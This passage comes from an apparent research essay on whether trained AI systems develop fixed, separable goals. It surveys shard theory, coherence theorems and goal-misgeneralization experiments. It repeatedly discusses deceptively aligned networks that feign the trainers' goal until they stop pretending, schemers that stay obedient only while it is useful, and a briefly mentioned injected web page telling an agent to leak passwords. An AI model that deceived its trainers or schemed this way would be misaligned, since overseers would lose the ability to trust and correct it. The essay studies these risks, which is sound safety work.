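Chess programs are a counterexample. A commenter on Wentworth's earlier essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* points out that Stockfish searches quickly because it has highly specialised ways of judging whether a move is likely to win. Those judgements would not help it hoard pawns instead, and its tables of solved endgames would have to be recomputed for the new goal. The same commenter notes that people can set out to build large cubes of iron but are far better at pursuing status.

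A planner could accept almost any goal and still be much better at pursuing some than others. This is a weaker objection to the simplicity argument than it seems, because a deceptively aligned network would work on the trainers' tasks throughout training, whatever its ultimate goal, and would develop the same kinds of heuristics as an honest network. Its specialisation would become a disadvantage only later, when it pursued a goal it had little practice with, such as maximising hydrogen.

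### Direct and amortized optimization

In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of arriving at good actions. (Conjecture is an AI safety company.) Direct optimization searches for an answer each time a situation comes up. Amortized optimization learns a general mapping from situations to answers during training and then reuses it. Writing U(s, a) for how good action a is in situation s:

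- direct: in each situation s, search for the action a that makes U(s, a) as high as possible
- amortized: during training, find weights φ such that the network's answers f<sub>φ</sub>(s) do well across the training situations, then output f<sub>φ</sub>(s) without searching

"Amortized" has roughly its financial meaning, since a large initial computation is spread over many uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that direct search takes 10,000 steps per decision, while learning the mapping takes a million steps and each use of it takes ten. After 50 decisions, direct search has taken 500,000 steps and the learned mapping 1,000,500. From the 101st decision onwards, the learned mapping has taken fewer steps in total.

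A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power, and it plays better the longer it searches. One that relies on a learned mapping would have to train on millions of games, and extra time per move wouldn't help it. Its behaviour in an unfamiliar position depends on how well the mapping generalises, and Millidge expects it to stay fairly close to what it did in training. A powerful direct optimizer can find plans unlike anything it has done before.

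Millidge thinks capable systems will mix planning with amortized computation. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, already used a learned network to suggest promising moves for its search to start from. People also mix the two, acting on habit when a task is familiar or their attention is divided, and planning when a task is new and they have the energy. Millidge is quite uncertain, but his best guess is that advanced AI systems will be mostly amortized because amortization takes so much less computation. He reads shard theory as mainly a description of amortized agents, and its central prediction as that future AI systems will be more like those agents than like AlphaGo.

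But the share of a system's computation that is amortized is weak evidence of which part controls its behavior. Ruthenis gives the example of a person who decides to make coffee because it fits into a larger plan, then carries out every hand movement by habit. Nearly all the computation is habitual, but a different plan would have led to different movements.

Amortized training may also produce a direct optimizer inside the network, if searching is the best way to get the right answers. Millidge accepts that this kind of optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues described as a mesa-optimizer, could arise. He thought the design of current networks made this difficult, because a single pass through the network has a fixed number of steps and can't loop. Language models can get around this limit by writing out their reasoning and reading it back in, so they can use as many passes as a long problem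 needs. Millidge mentions this in a footnote and calls it a very basic form of planning.

### Whether a planner needs one fixed goal

A planner that can pursue many goals still needs something to give it a goal. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist (2022) describes how much writing on AI risk assumes that an outermost loop does this. The system may play superb chess because it has a routine that tries to win at chess, but the loop decides when to run that routine, always to serve the same final goal. Nothing inside the loop can change that goal. A week later, in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist called such agents "wrapper-minds".

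People are a counterexample, because they became far more capable than other apes without this structure. Their goals change over the years, and they often welcome the change. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a key part of human intelligence as following chains of consequences from one domain to another. For example, a chess move can win a game and then a tournament, and the prize money can pay for a rental car to go and get milk. nostalgebraist agrees that people reason like this but denies that one fixed goal directs all of it. On this view, planning is a tool that a person can use for one goal after another.

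The difference matters because a wrapper-mind with the wrong goal would resist any attempt to change that goal, while an agent more like a person might have moral doubts and listen to arguments. One person who replied to nostalgebraist agreed that real learning systems probably have a spread of goals that shifts with the situation, and so expected moral uncertainty to arise by default. But they were more doubtful that people could persuade an agent much cleverer than themselves.

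Ruthenis defends the wrapper-mind but accepts that shards are a real stage in an agent's development. The argument starts much like Chan's: if training is varied enough, every substitute for the rewarded goal eventually fails, and only an agent that explicitly aims at that goal needs no more correction. Ruthenis adds that the agent must care about nothing else, because in some environments resources will be so scarce that any other interest causes failure. Ruthenis expects real training to move agents in this direction, though not necessarily all the way, as happened with humans.

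A critic pointed out that this argument conflates how an agent makes decisions with what it wants. A wrapper-mind could want something else and pretend to pursue the rewarded goal, like Hubinger's Pascal, and its behavior would give training nothing to correct. Ruthenis replied that such an agent would behave like one with the rewarded goal except in situations where it decided to stop pretending, and that more varied training leaves fewer of these situations. The critic thought this reply missed the danger, because trainers can cover only a tiny part of what an agent might meet.

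Another objection is that a collection of shards that did the right thing in every training environment would also need no further correction. Even if the wrapper-mind were the only design that needed no correction, gradient descent might not be able to reach it through small changes.

Ruthenis then restated the case in terms of memory, which makes it close to the crossover calculation. If the environment is so varied that the necessary heuristics won't fit in the network, the network has to contain something that generates new ones. Ruthenis thinks this generator would need authority to overrule the shards when they stopped working. The critic thought the shards could use the generator in unfamiliar situations and store the heuristics it produced, without giving it control. Both arrangements avoid storing a rule for every situation, so the savings in length don't favour either. Ruthenis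 was ambivalent about which to expect, and thought the real structure would probably be more convoluted than both.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes using the general planner to make AI systems safe, an approach he calls "Just Retarget the Search". If researchers had good enough tools for reading a network, they could find its internal concept of whatever they wanted it to aim at, such as the user's intentions, then find its search process and make that concept the target. This requires the network to have a suitable concept and a search process whose target can be changed. Retargeting the search would remove the risk that training leaves the wrong goal in place, though people would still have to choose the right target.

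The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised doubts in an exchange that *Highlights* reprints. He argued that a network limited to 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with those plans. If an agent thinks of ten plans and all ten are ways to fix a program, a new rule for choosing among them won't make it pursue something unrelated. Wentworth replied that real search methods narrow the options first, as in the calendar example, rather than listing whole plans and picking the best.

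The two turned out to be imagining different systems. Shah had pictured a network that was one big search for one goal, and saw no reason why gradient descent wouldn't fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. Wentworth had pictured a network that calls a search routine whenever it needs one. Shah asked what would decide the target of each search in such a network. If researchers could replace the part that chose targets with a fixed target and leave the system just as capable, gradient descent could presumably have done the same, with reward as the target.

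Wentworth answered that only the outermost search needs a new target, and that this search could keep setting subproblems as before. Shah accepted that this design was plausible but still expected real systems to be more closely fitted to their training and to rely less on search.

They also disagreed about whether the method would work on an adult human, given full access to the brain. Shah thought it wouldn't. Wentworth thought it basically would, but would produce someone who pursued one thing single-mindedly, quite unlike a normal person. If Wentworth is right, a person can have a retargetable planner for a whole lifetime without one fixed goal ever controlling it. The generality argument would then explain why a system has a planner that can be given a goal, but not why any particular goal would stay in place.

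### Goals that arrive in a prompt

Language-model agents are now the clearest example of a planner that takes its goal from outside. These agents are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or command line. A user might prompt one to find out why a program crashes and fix it. The model tries to reproduce the crash, reads the error, guesses the cause, edits the code and tests it again. Given a different prompt, the same model, with the same weights, will plan a holiday or check a proof.

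These agents can pursue a goal for a long time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months. Less tidy work is still harder for them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

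A prompt fits the definition of a goal slot well, since it is separate from the planner and anyone can change it without changing the weights. The tasks are too long and varied for a memorised routine, so the model has to set subgoals and drop the ones that fail. A learned habit of setting subgoals, checking results and trying something else is a planner in the sense that matters here, because it finds actions that lead to a given outcome. This is true even if each step is amortized, with the network having learned from examples how people go about things. By Wentworth's argument, training would produce such a planner because developers train these models on many kinds of task, and a model that always tried to fix crashing programs would fail when someone asked it to arrange a holiday.

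This is strong evidence against the idea that trained networks can't separate planning from what they plan for. Millidge's argument in *Orthogonality is expensive* may still hold for full flexibility at run time, but language models show that a great deal of flexibility is practical.

But an agent's behavior depends on more than its prompt. The agent might carry out one request and refuse the next. If it comes across a web page that tells it to send the user's passwords to a stranger, it has to treat that text differently from the user's instructions, although both reach it as words. Something in the weights determines which words become the planner's goal, and being able to change the prompt doesn't show that this part of the network is a slot.

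Any of the designs discussed so far could lead a network to follow the prompt and spend 27 hours faithfully fixing a program. A network like Luther follows the prompt because it has a pointer to what its trainers want. A network like Pascal follows it because cooperating serves some other goal for now. A network of shards could follow it because of many separate habits of compliance, each triggered by a different kind of request or source.

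The prompt also doesn't change the calculation of description lengths, because it isn't part of the network. The relevant length is that of the part of the network that decides whether to follow the prompt, and the earlier odds apply there unchanged. A strict simplicity prior would slightly favour an arbitrary goal over a pointer to what the trainers want, and would overwhelmingly favour it over a dozen contextual habits of compliance. A weak prior would favour none of the three by much.

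## Whether context-dependent values would merge into one goal

A network that follows its prompt because of many context-dependent habits might not keep those habits for long. Many people who expect capable agents to become coherent accept that training produces something like shards. But they argue that a capable agent will merge its shards into one goal, either because contradictory values waste resources or because an agent that examines its own values will want to resolve the contradictions.

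### How shifting weights can waste money

Suppose a collector has a stamp shard and a coin shard, and will take one stamp or coin home at the end of the day. Each shard bids 5 for taking home its own kind of item, 0 for the other kind, and −1 for every dollar spent. The collector walks between two rooms. One is full of stamps, and there the stamp shard has a weight of 1 and the coin shard 0.2. The other is full of coins, and the weights are reversed. A dealer in each room charges $1 to swap a stamp for a coin or a coin for a stamp.

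Swapping a coin for a stamp raises the stamp shard's bid by 5 − 1 = 4 and lowers the coin shard's by 5 + 1 = 6. In the stamp room, the total score rises by 1 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.8, so the collector makes the swap.

| Weights (stamp shard, coin shard) | Swapping a coin for a stamp | Swapping a stamp for a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Stamp room: 1 and 0.2 | +2.8 | −5.2 |
| Coin room: 0.2 and 1 | −5.2 | +2.8 |
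| Both rooms: 0.6 and 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

A collector who enters the coin room with a stamp pays to swap it for a coin, then goes next door and pays to swap the coin for a stamp. After ten round trips, the collector has a stamp and $20 less than at the start, which is worse by both shards' standards.

Fixed weights prevent this loss. For any weights, the changes in score from the two swaps add up to −2 times the sum of the weights, so they can't both be positive. The collector might pay once for a favourite item but would never pay to swap it back. Fixed weights also make the weighted sum a single utility function, the same in every room.

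Yudkowsky makes the general case for consistency in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. When offered a mushroom slice, they pay a penny to have pineapple instead, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. They end up with the original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because another available strategy does strictly better.

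He applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines saves one life with money that could have saved 30. To avoid mistakes like this, the administrator has to act as if each life had a consistent price.

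But the administrator needn't have any price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life saved, rejects every option above $600,000, and sees none in between, any price in that range fits his choices equally well. Coherence is therefore a property of choices, and a system could be coherent without a goal slot. The argument also doesn't determine what the agent values, since there are six consistent ways to rank three pizza toppings and any of them would keep the agent from losing the penny.

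### What the theorems require

The best-known theorem in this area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives exact conditions for coherence. An agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
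- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble on X to the same gamble on Y, when both gambles otherwise give the same third option.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

None of these axioms concerns losing money. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents who fail to maximise expected utility risk following a dominated strategy. Some of the theorems people cite concern only an agent's beliefs. Another, the complete class theorem, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The link between violating the axioms and losing money has to come from arguments like the one about pizza, which depend on assumptions about how the agent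 behaves.

An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it always has to choose something. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make them prefer that pot. If they still have no preference with the dollar added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

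A gap can lead to a loss. Suppose this person can take the egg and a dollar now, or wait and then choose between the album and the egg alone. They might wait, since they don't prefer the egg and dollar to the album, and then take the egg alone. They have lost a dollar, though their preferences didn't require it. Thornley points out that they can avoid all such losses by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. He proves that this rule never makes them act against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know in advance what offers will come, and they can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

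The rule would also save the collector nearly all of the $20. Suppose the collector's lasting preferences are only those both shards share, so the collector has no lasting preference between stamps and coins. The collector enters the coin room with a stamp and $20 and leaves with a coin and $19. Another swap in the stamp room would leave the collector with a stamp and $18. The rule forbids this swap because the collector has already turned down a stamp and $20, which is better. Following the rule requires a memory of past offers and something that can overrule whichever shard is most active, but it doesn't require a fixed exchange rate between stamps and coins.

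Yudkowsky uses "coherence theorems" more loosely, for results that each link one kind of self-defeating behavior to one kind of consistency, and there are many of these. But Thornley's criticism still matters here, because an agent made of shards is the sort of agent that might have gaps in its preferences.

What counts as a loss also depends on what the agent wants. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay by Katja Grace, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This person ends up where they started with less money, but they may have wanted a holiday. The collector might likewise be happy to pay $1 to hold a stamp in a room full of stamps. As with Pope's brick, any behavior fits some utility function if one has enough freedom to choose the outcomes. A companion essay, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments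 imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, concludes that coherence doesn't logically require an agent to be goal-directed.

So the exploitation argument is strong when an agent's shards favor a lasting outcome, such as what the collector takes home, and the agent often meets situations where its contradictions cause large losses. An agent that entered the coin room once a year would lose very little by leaving its weights unchanged.

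### Committees and contracts

Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that several goals can coexist in one system without waste. He imagines a two-member committee that changes its pizza order only if neither member objects. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. Nobody can get it to pay for a series of swaps that ends with its original order, yet no utility function over toppings describes its choices. Wentworth showed that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options.

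Wentworth used financial markets as a real example. Each trader may have a utility function, but the market's behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and therefore on the market's history. He also guessed that a full scan of a human brain would look more like several optimizers negotiating than a single one.

If each of the collector's shards had a veto, the collector would keep whatever item they started with and lose nothing. The waste in the original example came from the changing weights, not merely from having two shards.

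Four years later Wentworth changed his mind, after the AI safety researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that committee members would make deals. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, has the two of them choosing pizza together. These are the values they assign to three of the toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

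John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They could do better by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. Suppose that over many evenings they could move from mushroom to anchovy ten times and from anchovy to pepperoni twenty times. John agrees never to veto, and David agrees to veto only half the time, at random. On average they eat ten fewer mushroom pizzas, ten more pepperoni pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas, so each gains ten points.

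The members can make a deal of this kind whenever the committee prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. Once they have made all such deals, the committee's resulting preferences can fit a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because a system that has them can do better by its own standards by completing them.

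They describe the argument as a sketch and list several weak points. One is that John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they sign the contract. They might also disagree about which offers are likely, so there may be no contract that appeals to both. This disagreement should be less of a problem for shards, which share one world model in Pope and Turner's account. But shards can't sign a contract, so either gradient descent has to find the better arrangement or the agent has to work it out and change itself.

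A theorem in welfare economics describes what a merged goal would look like. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) restates John Harsanyi's 1955 version. Suppose every member of a society maximises expected utility, and so does the society as a whole. If the society also respects preferences that all its members share, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. With shards in place of people, this describes the collector with fixed weights.

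However, the theorem assumes that the whole society maximises expected utility, and the dispute is about whether the whole agent does. In *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) drop the assumption that preferences are complete and find that a set of utility functions, rather than a single one, then represents the society's preferences. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights, so a collector who cares five times as much about stamps as about coins is as coherent as one who cares about both equally.

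### The values handshake

Turner himself has told a story in which shards merge. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a robot that already knows a lot about the world. Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds, then for solving mazes and winning chess games that end near a diamond. It develops a strong diamond shard and weaker shards for power, reward, games and human approval. Turner wanted to know whether simple training could make an AI system care about something chosen in advance, and he picked diamonds because they are much easier to specify than human values. He didn't mean the story to be reassuring in other respects, since the AI kills everyone before it starts making diamonds in earnest.

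In the story, the AI learns about its own shards because it needs to predict what it will do. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when there are some nearby. When imagining walking past a bag of pretzels on the way out of the house, this person will wrongly predict that they'll leave without eating any, unless they know that being near the bag will make them want some.

Once the AI understands its shards, it notices that they interfere with each other. When diamonds are nearby, a shard for looking at diamonds makes it stop and look, and it misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Collecting those first would be better for both shards, because the AI could still come back and look at the ones nearby. It therefore rewrites itself to follow a more consistent policy. Turner calls this agreement between shards a "values handshake", and it leaves the AI with one utility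 function that is active in every situation.

Turner and the people who expect coherence therefore agree more about where an agent might end up than their other disputes suggest. They differ mainly about what the final utility function would contain. Turner sees it as a rule the shards adopt to get more of what they already want. The diamond shard would oppose any utility function it could foresee leading to no diamonds. In a note added two months later, Turner said the story wasn't about an AI that maximises only diamonds. He thinks it would be extremely hard and unnatural to get an agent to settle on a single quantity.

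### Which values survive reflection

Soares raised several objections to Turner's story. Training that teaches an AI to think well will also reward goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world. Even the goals related to diamonds may be about glittering things, or being near diamonds, rather than about diamonds existing. Most importantly, the outcome of reflection depends heavily on how the agent resolves its internal conflicts.

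Soares gives the example of people who could never bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one but could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this contradiction might decide to care about people they can't see, or they might decide to care no more about the people in front of them than about distant ones. Either change would make them more consistent. The stronger feeling doesn't always win, either. Someone might greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right.

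Turner accepts that the story could go wrong in these ways, but thinks the outcome is partly predictable. A shard that is strong in everyday life may lose if it is inactive during reflection, or if it directly opposes other powerful shards, as a taste for mockery opposes kindness. Many other conflicts are only over resources. An agent that wanted both diamonds and staples could use some comets for diamonds and others for staples, so neither shard would need to remove the other.

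The outcome of reflection depends heavily on which shards are active during it. One reader of the exchange suggested that shards for doing science or seeking power would have an advantage, because they are closely tied to the planning that reflection requires. The reader contrasted these with an urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in view. Someone with that urge need not conclude that eating ice cream is morally valuable, and on reflection may treat the urge as an obstacle to plan around, as people do when they hide their Oreos.

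On AXRP, Pope gives a similar account of which human preferences last. Most people would happily take a pill that made them better at one programming language than another, but not one that stopped them being a good person. Pope thinks people come to endorse some of their preferences partly because others encourage those preferences, and partly because people have learned preferences about what kind of person to be. If this is right, learned values guide reflection, and an AI system with different learned values could reflect just as carefully and reach different conclusions.

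Turner's reply to Soares works only if the AI still has its concept of a diamond and its desire for diamonds when it starts to reflect. He lists this among the story's open questions. For example, an AI that thinks of itself as a robot might discover that it runs on computers spread across a server farm, and it is unclear what a desire to be near diamonds would then lead it to do.

### Whether capable minds systematize their values

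In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes another way values could merge. He uses the term for the process by which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare and treat other values as ways to achieve it. Ngo compares this to how general relativity made Newton's mechanics a special case.

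A systematizing agent has to balance simplicity against keeping the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. Bargaining between shards can preserve what each one values, but systematization may leave some values with almost no influence. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only when it is useful, and starts to lie. He is broadly sympathetic to shard theory but thinks discussions of it have neglected changes like this one.

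According to one reply to Ngo, apparently by Ruthenis, an agent that cares about X, Y and Z has no obvious reason to start caring about W just because W sums them up neatly. The agent might use W as a shortcut when it has to decide quickly, but it should check now and then that W still serves X, Y and Z.

Ruthenis had earlier proposed that shards and a single goal both exist. In this picture, the brain develops a general planner to satisfy the combined preferences of all its shards. The planner explains why people can change their behavior quickly after hearing an argument, and why someone living under a dictatorship can pretend to have values they lack. But many shards are only reactions to particular situations, so the planner first has to turn them into goals. There are often several reasonable ways to do that, and people can make mistakes. A unified goal built this way would still consist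 of the shards' preferences, and would be much more complex than the goals Ngo has in mind.

The reply to Ngo explains systematization as a side effect of thinking at larger scales. Someone who likes Alice and Bob and often thinks about whole populations will find it easier to work with "people are good" than to track two individuals. An ideal agent would remember that it cared about humanity only for the sake of Alice and Bob, but humans tend to forget this, and the shortcut becomes a value in its own right.

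Ngo answers that the original values are often too vague to go back to. A person may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, and wrong to push someone onto the tracks to save the five, while also believing that using a lever makes no moral difference. A broader principle would settle what to do where these rules don't. But another reader pointed out that the person could add an exception instead. Expert chess players often improve by making their rules more detailed and adding exceptions, and moral judgement might develop the same way.

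People vary so much in how far they systematize their values that capable minds probably don't have to do it. Ngo notes that people rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food. Even in morality, the habit seems to depend partly on culture. Readers of his essay cite work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that educated Westerners were the most likely to justify moral judgements by whether anyone comes to harm, though less educated people also have a planner and a world model. Carlsmith likewise expects even somewhat superhuman systems to keep some of their brittle heuristics.

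Ngo calls his account very speculative and thinks AI systems may systematize their values much less than humans do. Human brains have less capacity and less data than large neural networks, so they need simplicity more.

Language models might develop new goals more directly, because they can reason about their goals in words. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, a 2025 post by Seth Herd, describes a hypothetical future agent called SuperClaude that thinks at length about complicated tasks. Herd expects such an agent to think about its own goals too. If it has long-term memory, it can save its conclusions and act on them later without further training. He finds these conclusions very hard to predict, because a long chain of reasoning can lead the agent to questions unlike anything in its training.

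This makes the reflection in Turner's story easier to imagine, since today's models already write out their reasoning. It also means that an agent's goals could change after its developers finished testing it. But a conclusion stored in an agent's memory would affect its behavior only if the agent had some disposition to act on it, and that disposition would have to compete with its other habits. Experiments can address the separate question of how consistently language models choose at present.

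### Unified goals and arbitrary goals

Even if an agent's values merge into one goal, that goal need not be arbitrary, though people often conflate the two claims. Exploitation, contracts and reflection give reasons to expect merging, but these reasons apply equally to an agent that merges honesty with kindness and to one that ends up wanting hydrogen.

In Hubinger's argument, "maximise hydrogen" is a serious candidate because it is short and the argument compares all the long-term goals that a network might have. An agent that merges its own shards starts from a much smaller set of goals, because it judges any proposed goal by what those shards favour, and training rewarded each shard for something. If none of them favours hydrogen, the agent has no reason to consider that goal when it merges them.

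Simplicity could still influence the outcome. Ngo's balance between simplicity and conservatism can be written as a formula, although he doesn't do so himself:

score of a goal = existing values preserved − λ × length in bits

Here λ is the weight on simplicity. Suppose an assistant has twelve contextual values, including helpfulness, honesty, appearing trustworthy and building emotional connections with users. The table uses invented figures to show which of four goals scores highest at each value of λ.

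| Possible unified goal | Values preserved, out of 100 | Length in bits | Highest score when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve values with fixed weights | 100 | 180 | below 0.17 |
| What users would want on reflection | 80 | 60 | 0.17 to 0.5 |
| Influence over people | 60 | 20 | 0.5 to 6 |
| As much hydrogen as possible | 0 | 10 | above 6 |

Hydrogen comes out ahead only if the agent would give up 60 of its 100 points to save ten bits. Ngo doubts that agents would do this, because they would have to abandon nearly everything they cared about before. He also expects even very advanced AI systems to have concepts at many scales, so "power" or "human flourishing" might be almost as simple for them as some arrangement of molecules. Pope is more sceptical and doubts, though not very confidently, that any process could point a deep learning system at an arbitrary goal.

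However, all this assumes that the agent's earlier values affect its later ones. If gradient descent merges the shards and the order of learning makes no difference, they may have no effect on the final goal. Training could then produce a simple, unrelated goal for the reasons Hubinger gave. But that argument still depends on a strong simplicity bias and low path dependence. For someone who doubts those assumptions, the tendency of agents to become coherent is no new reason to expect arbitrary goals.

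People who expect coherence can answer that a goal can be disastrous without being arbitrary. "Influence over people" is clearly connected to the assistant's training, and it wins for a wide range of λ in the table. Ngo thinks that an AI system that values emotional connections with humans or appearing trustworthy might end up with that goal, and that one that values curiosity and gaining access to tools might come to want power. Soares expects that whatever best satisfied a mixture of imperfect substitutes for diamonds would contain no real diamonds.

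Readers of the exchange between Soares and Turner argued about whether humans are evidence for this view. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and gave them desires for sex and for looking after children. With contraception, people can satisfy their desire for sex without having children, and birth rates tend to fall as education and income rise. Yet most people still have children, and many want them for their own sake. Selection for descendants clearly shaped human values, but nobody could have predicted today's birth rates from that alone.

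Merging could also produce a schemer whose goal came from its training. Ngo compares this to a politician who sincerely promises to govern well and thinks hard about what to do with power only after winning the election. An AI system might behave well throughout training because it valued honesty and obedience, then merge its values when it met an unfamiliar situation. After that, it might stay honest and obedient, but only because doing so was useful for the time being.

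Ngo also describes the opposite process, which he calls value concretization. If an AI system wants resources in general but trains only on tasks where the resource is money, it may end up wanting only money. Similarly, a hidden goal that rarely affects what a system does may be simpler to drop than to keep, and further training could leave the system wanting to behave well for its own sake.

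## What game-playing agents show about separable goals

By definition, the contents of a goal slot can change without the planner changing. This suggests a test that doesn't require counting bits or guessing what an agent would decide on reflection. Researchers can find the part of a trained network that seems to hold its goal, edit only that part, and see what the network does. If the network has a goal slot, a small edit should redirect all its behaviour, and it should pursue the new goal as competently as the old one. If its values are entangled with its skills, the edit should redirect it only partly or only in some situations, or make it less competent.

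Some agents would pass this test because developers built them to. A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as an input separate from its observations. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) writes such a policy as π(a | s, φ(g)), the probability of action a in situation s, given an encoding φ of the goal g. Changing g changes the goal the agent pursues without changing its weights. Most of the game-playing agents discussed below had no such input. Each trained on one game with one kind of reward, so any separable goal would have had to develop during training.

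The test also requires working out what an edit changed. Swapping the signs in the basic chess program's scoring line could make it move differently, and so could giving it a false picture of the board, but only the first changes its goal. An edit inside a neural network could work in either way, and it is often hard to tell which.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The first experiments changed the game instead of the network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. It trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored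 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it while moving through the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares increased the likelihood further. A second replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. Its agent went for coins anywhere in a level.

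These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that all goals fitting the training data are equally likely. The 2,000 levels (two per cent of 100,000) rule out "always run right", but they leave an enormous number of other goals, such as fetching the coin in those 2,000 levels and running right in all others. As in the addition example, if all the remaining goals were equally likely, the agent would almost certainly learn one of these, whereas Hubinger's simplicity prior gives more weight to the shorter rule, "get the coin".

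The original result also fits a simplicity prior, if running right is easier to represent than finding a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal. They saw the same behaviour when they repeated training from different random starting points.

But the 2% result is less reassuring about deceptively aligned networks. Agents that ran right lost reward in the levels with moved coins. A network that fetched coins only to avoid modification would fetch the moved ones too, and so lose no reward.

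The wrong goals in these experiments all had an obvious connection to reward. In another game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were valuable. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. An attraction to keys, unlike a goal of maximising hydrogen, is the kind of value that Pope and Turner's account predicts, since picking up keys had so often led to reward.

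The CoinRun agent also had an obvious candidate for a goal slot in its critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. A separate part, the actor, chooses moves. The critic gave high values to positions near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor should have stopped there if it shared the critic's goal. It ran through the wall in all 114 cases, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it.

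The critic's estimates guide training, but the actor doesn't use them during play, so replacing the critic after training wouldn't redirect the agent. A critic can also contain knowledge of how its environment works, not just values. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent trained on the game Crafter, in which players collect materials and tools. Researchers changed one detail of a situation at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate changed. They concluded that the critic had learned a model of how the game works, and that it used the contents of the agent's inventory as a measure of progress through the game.

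### Moving the cheese inside a network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study supervised by Alex Turner, tested whether one of these networks could be redirected. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes a small image of the maze as input. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

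To find out what made the difference, the researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
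- the number of steps from the split to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese.

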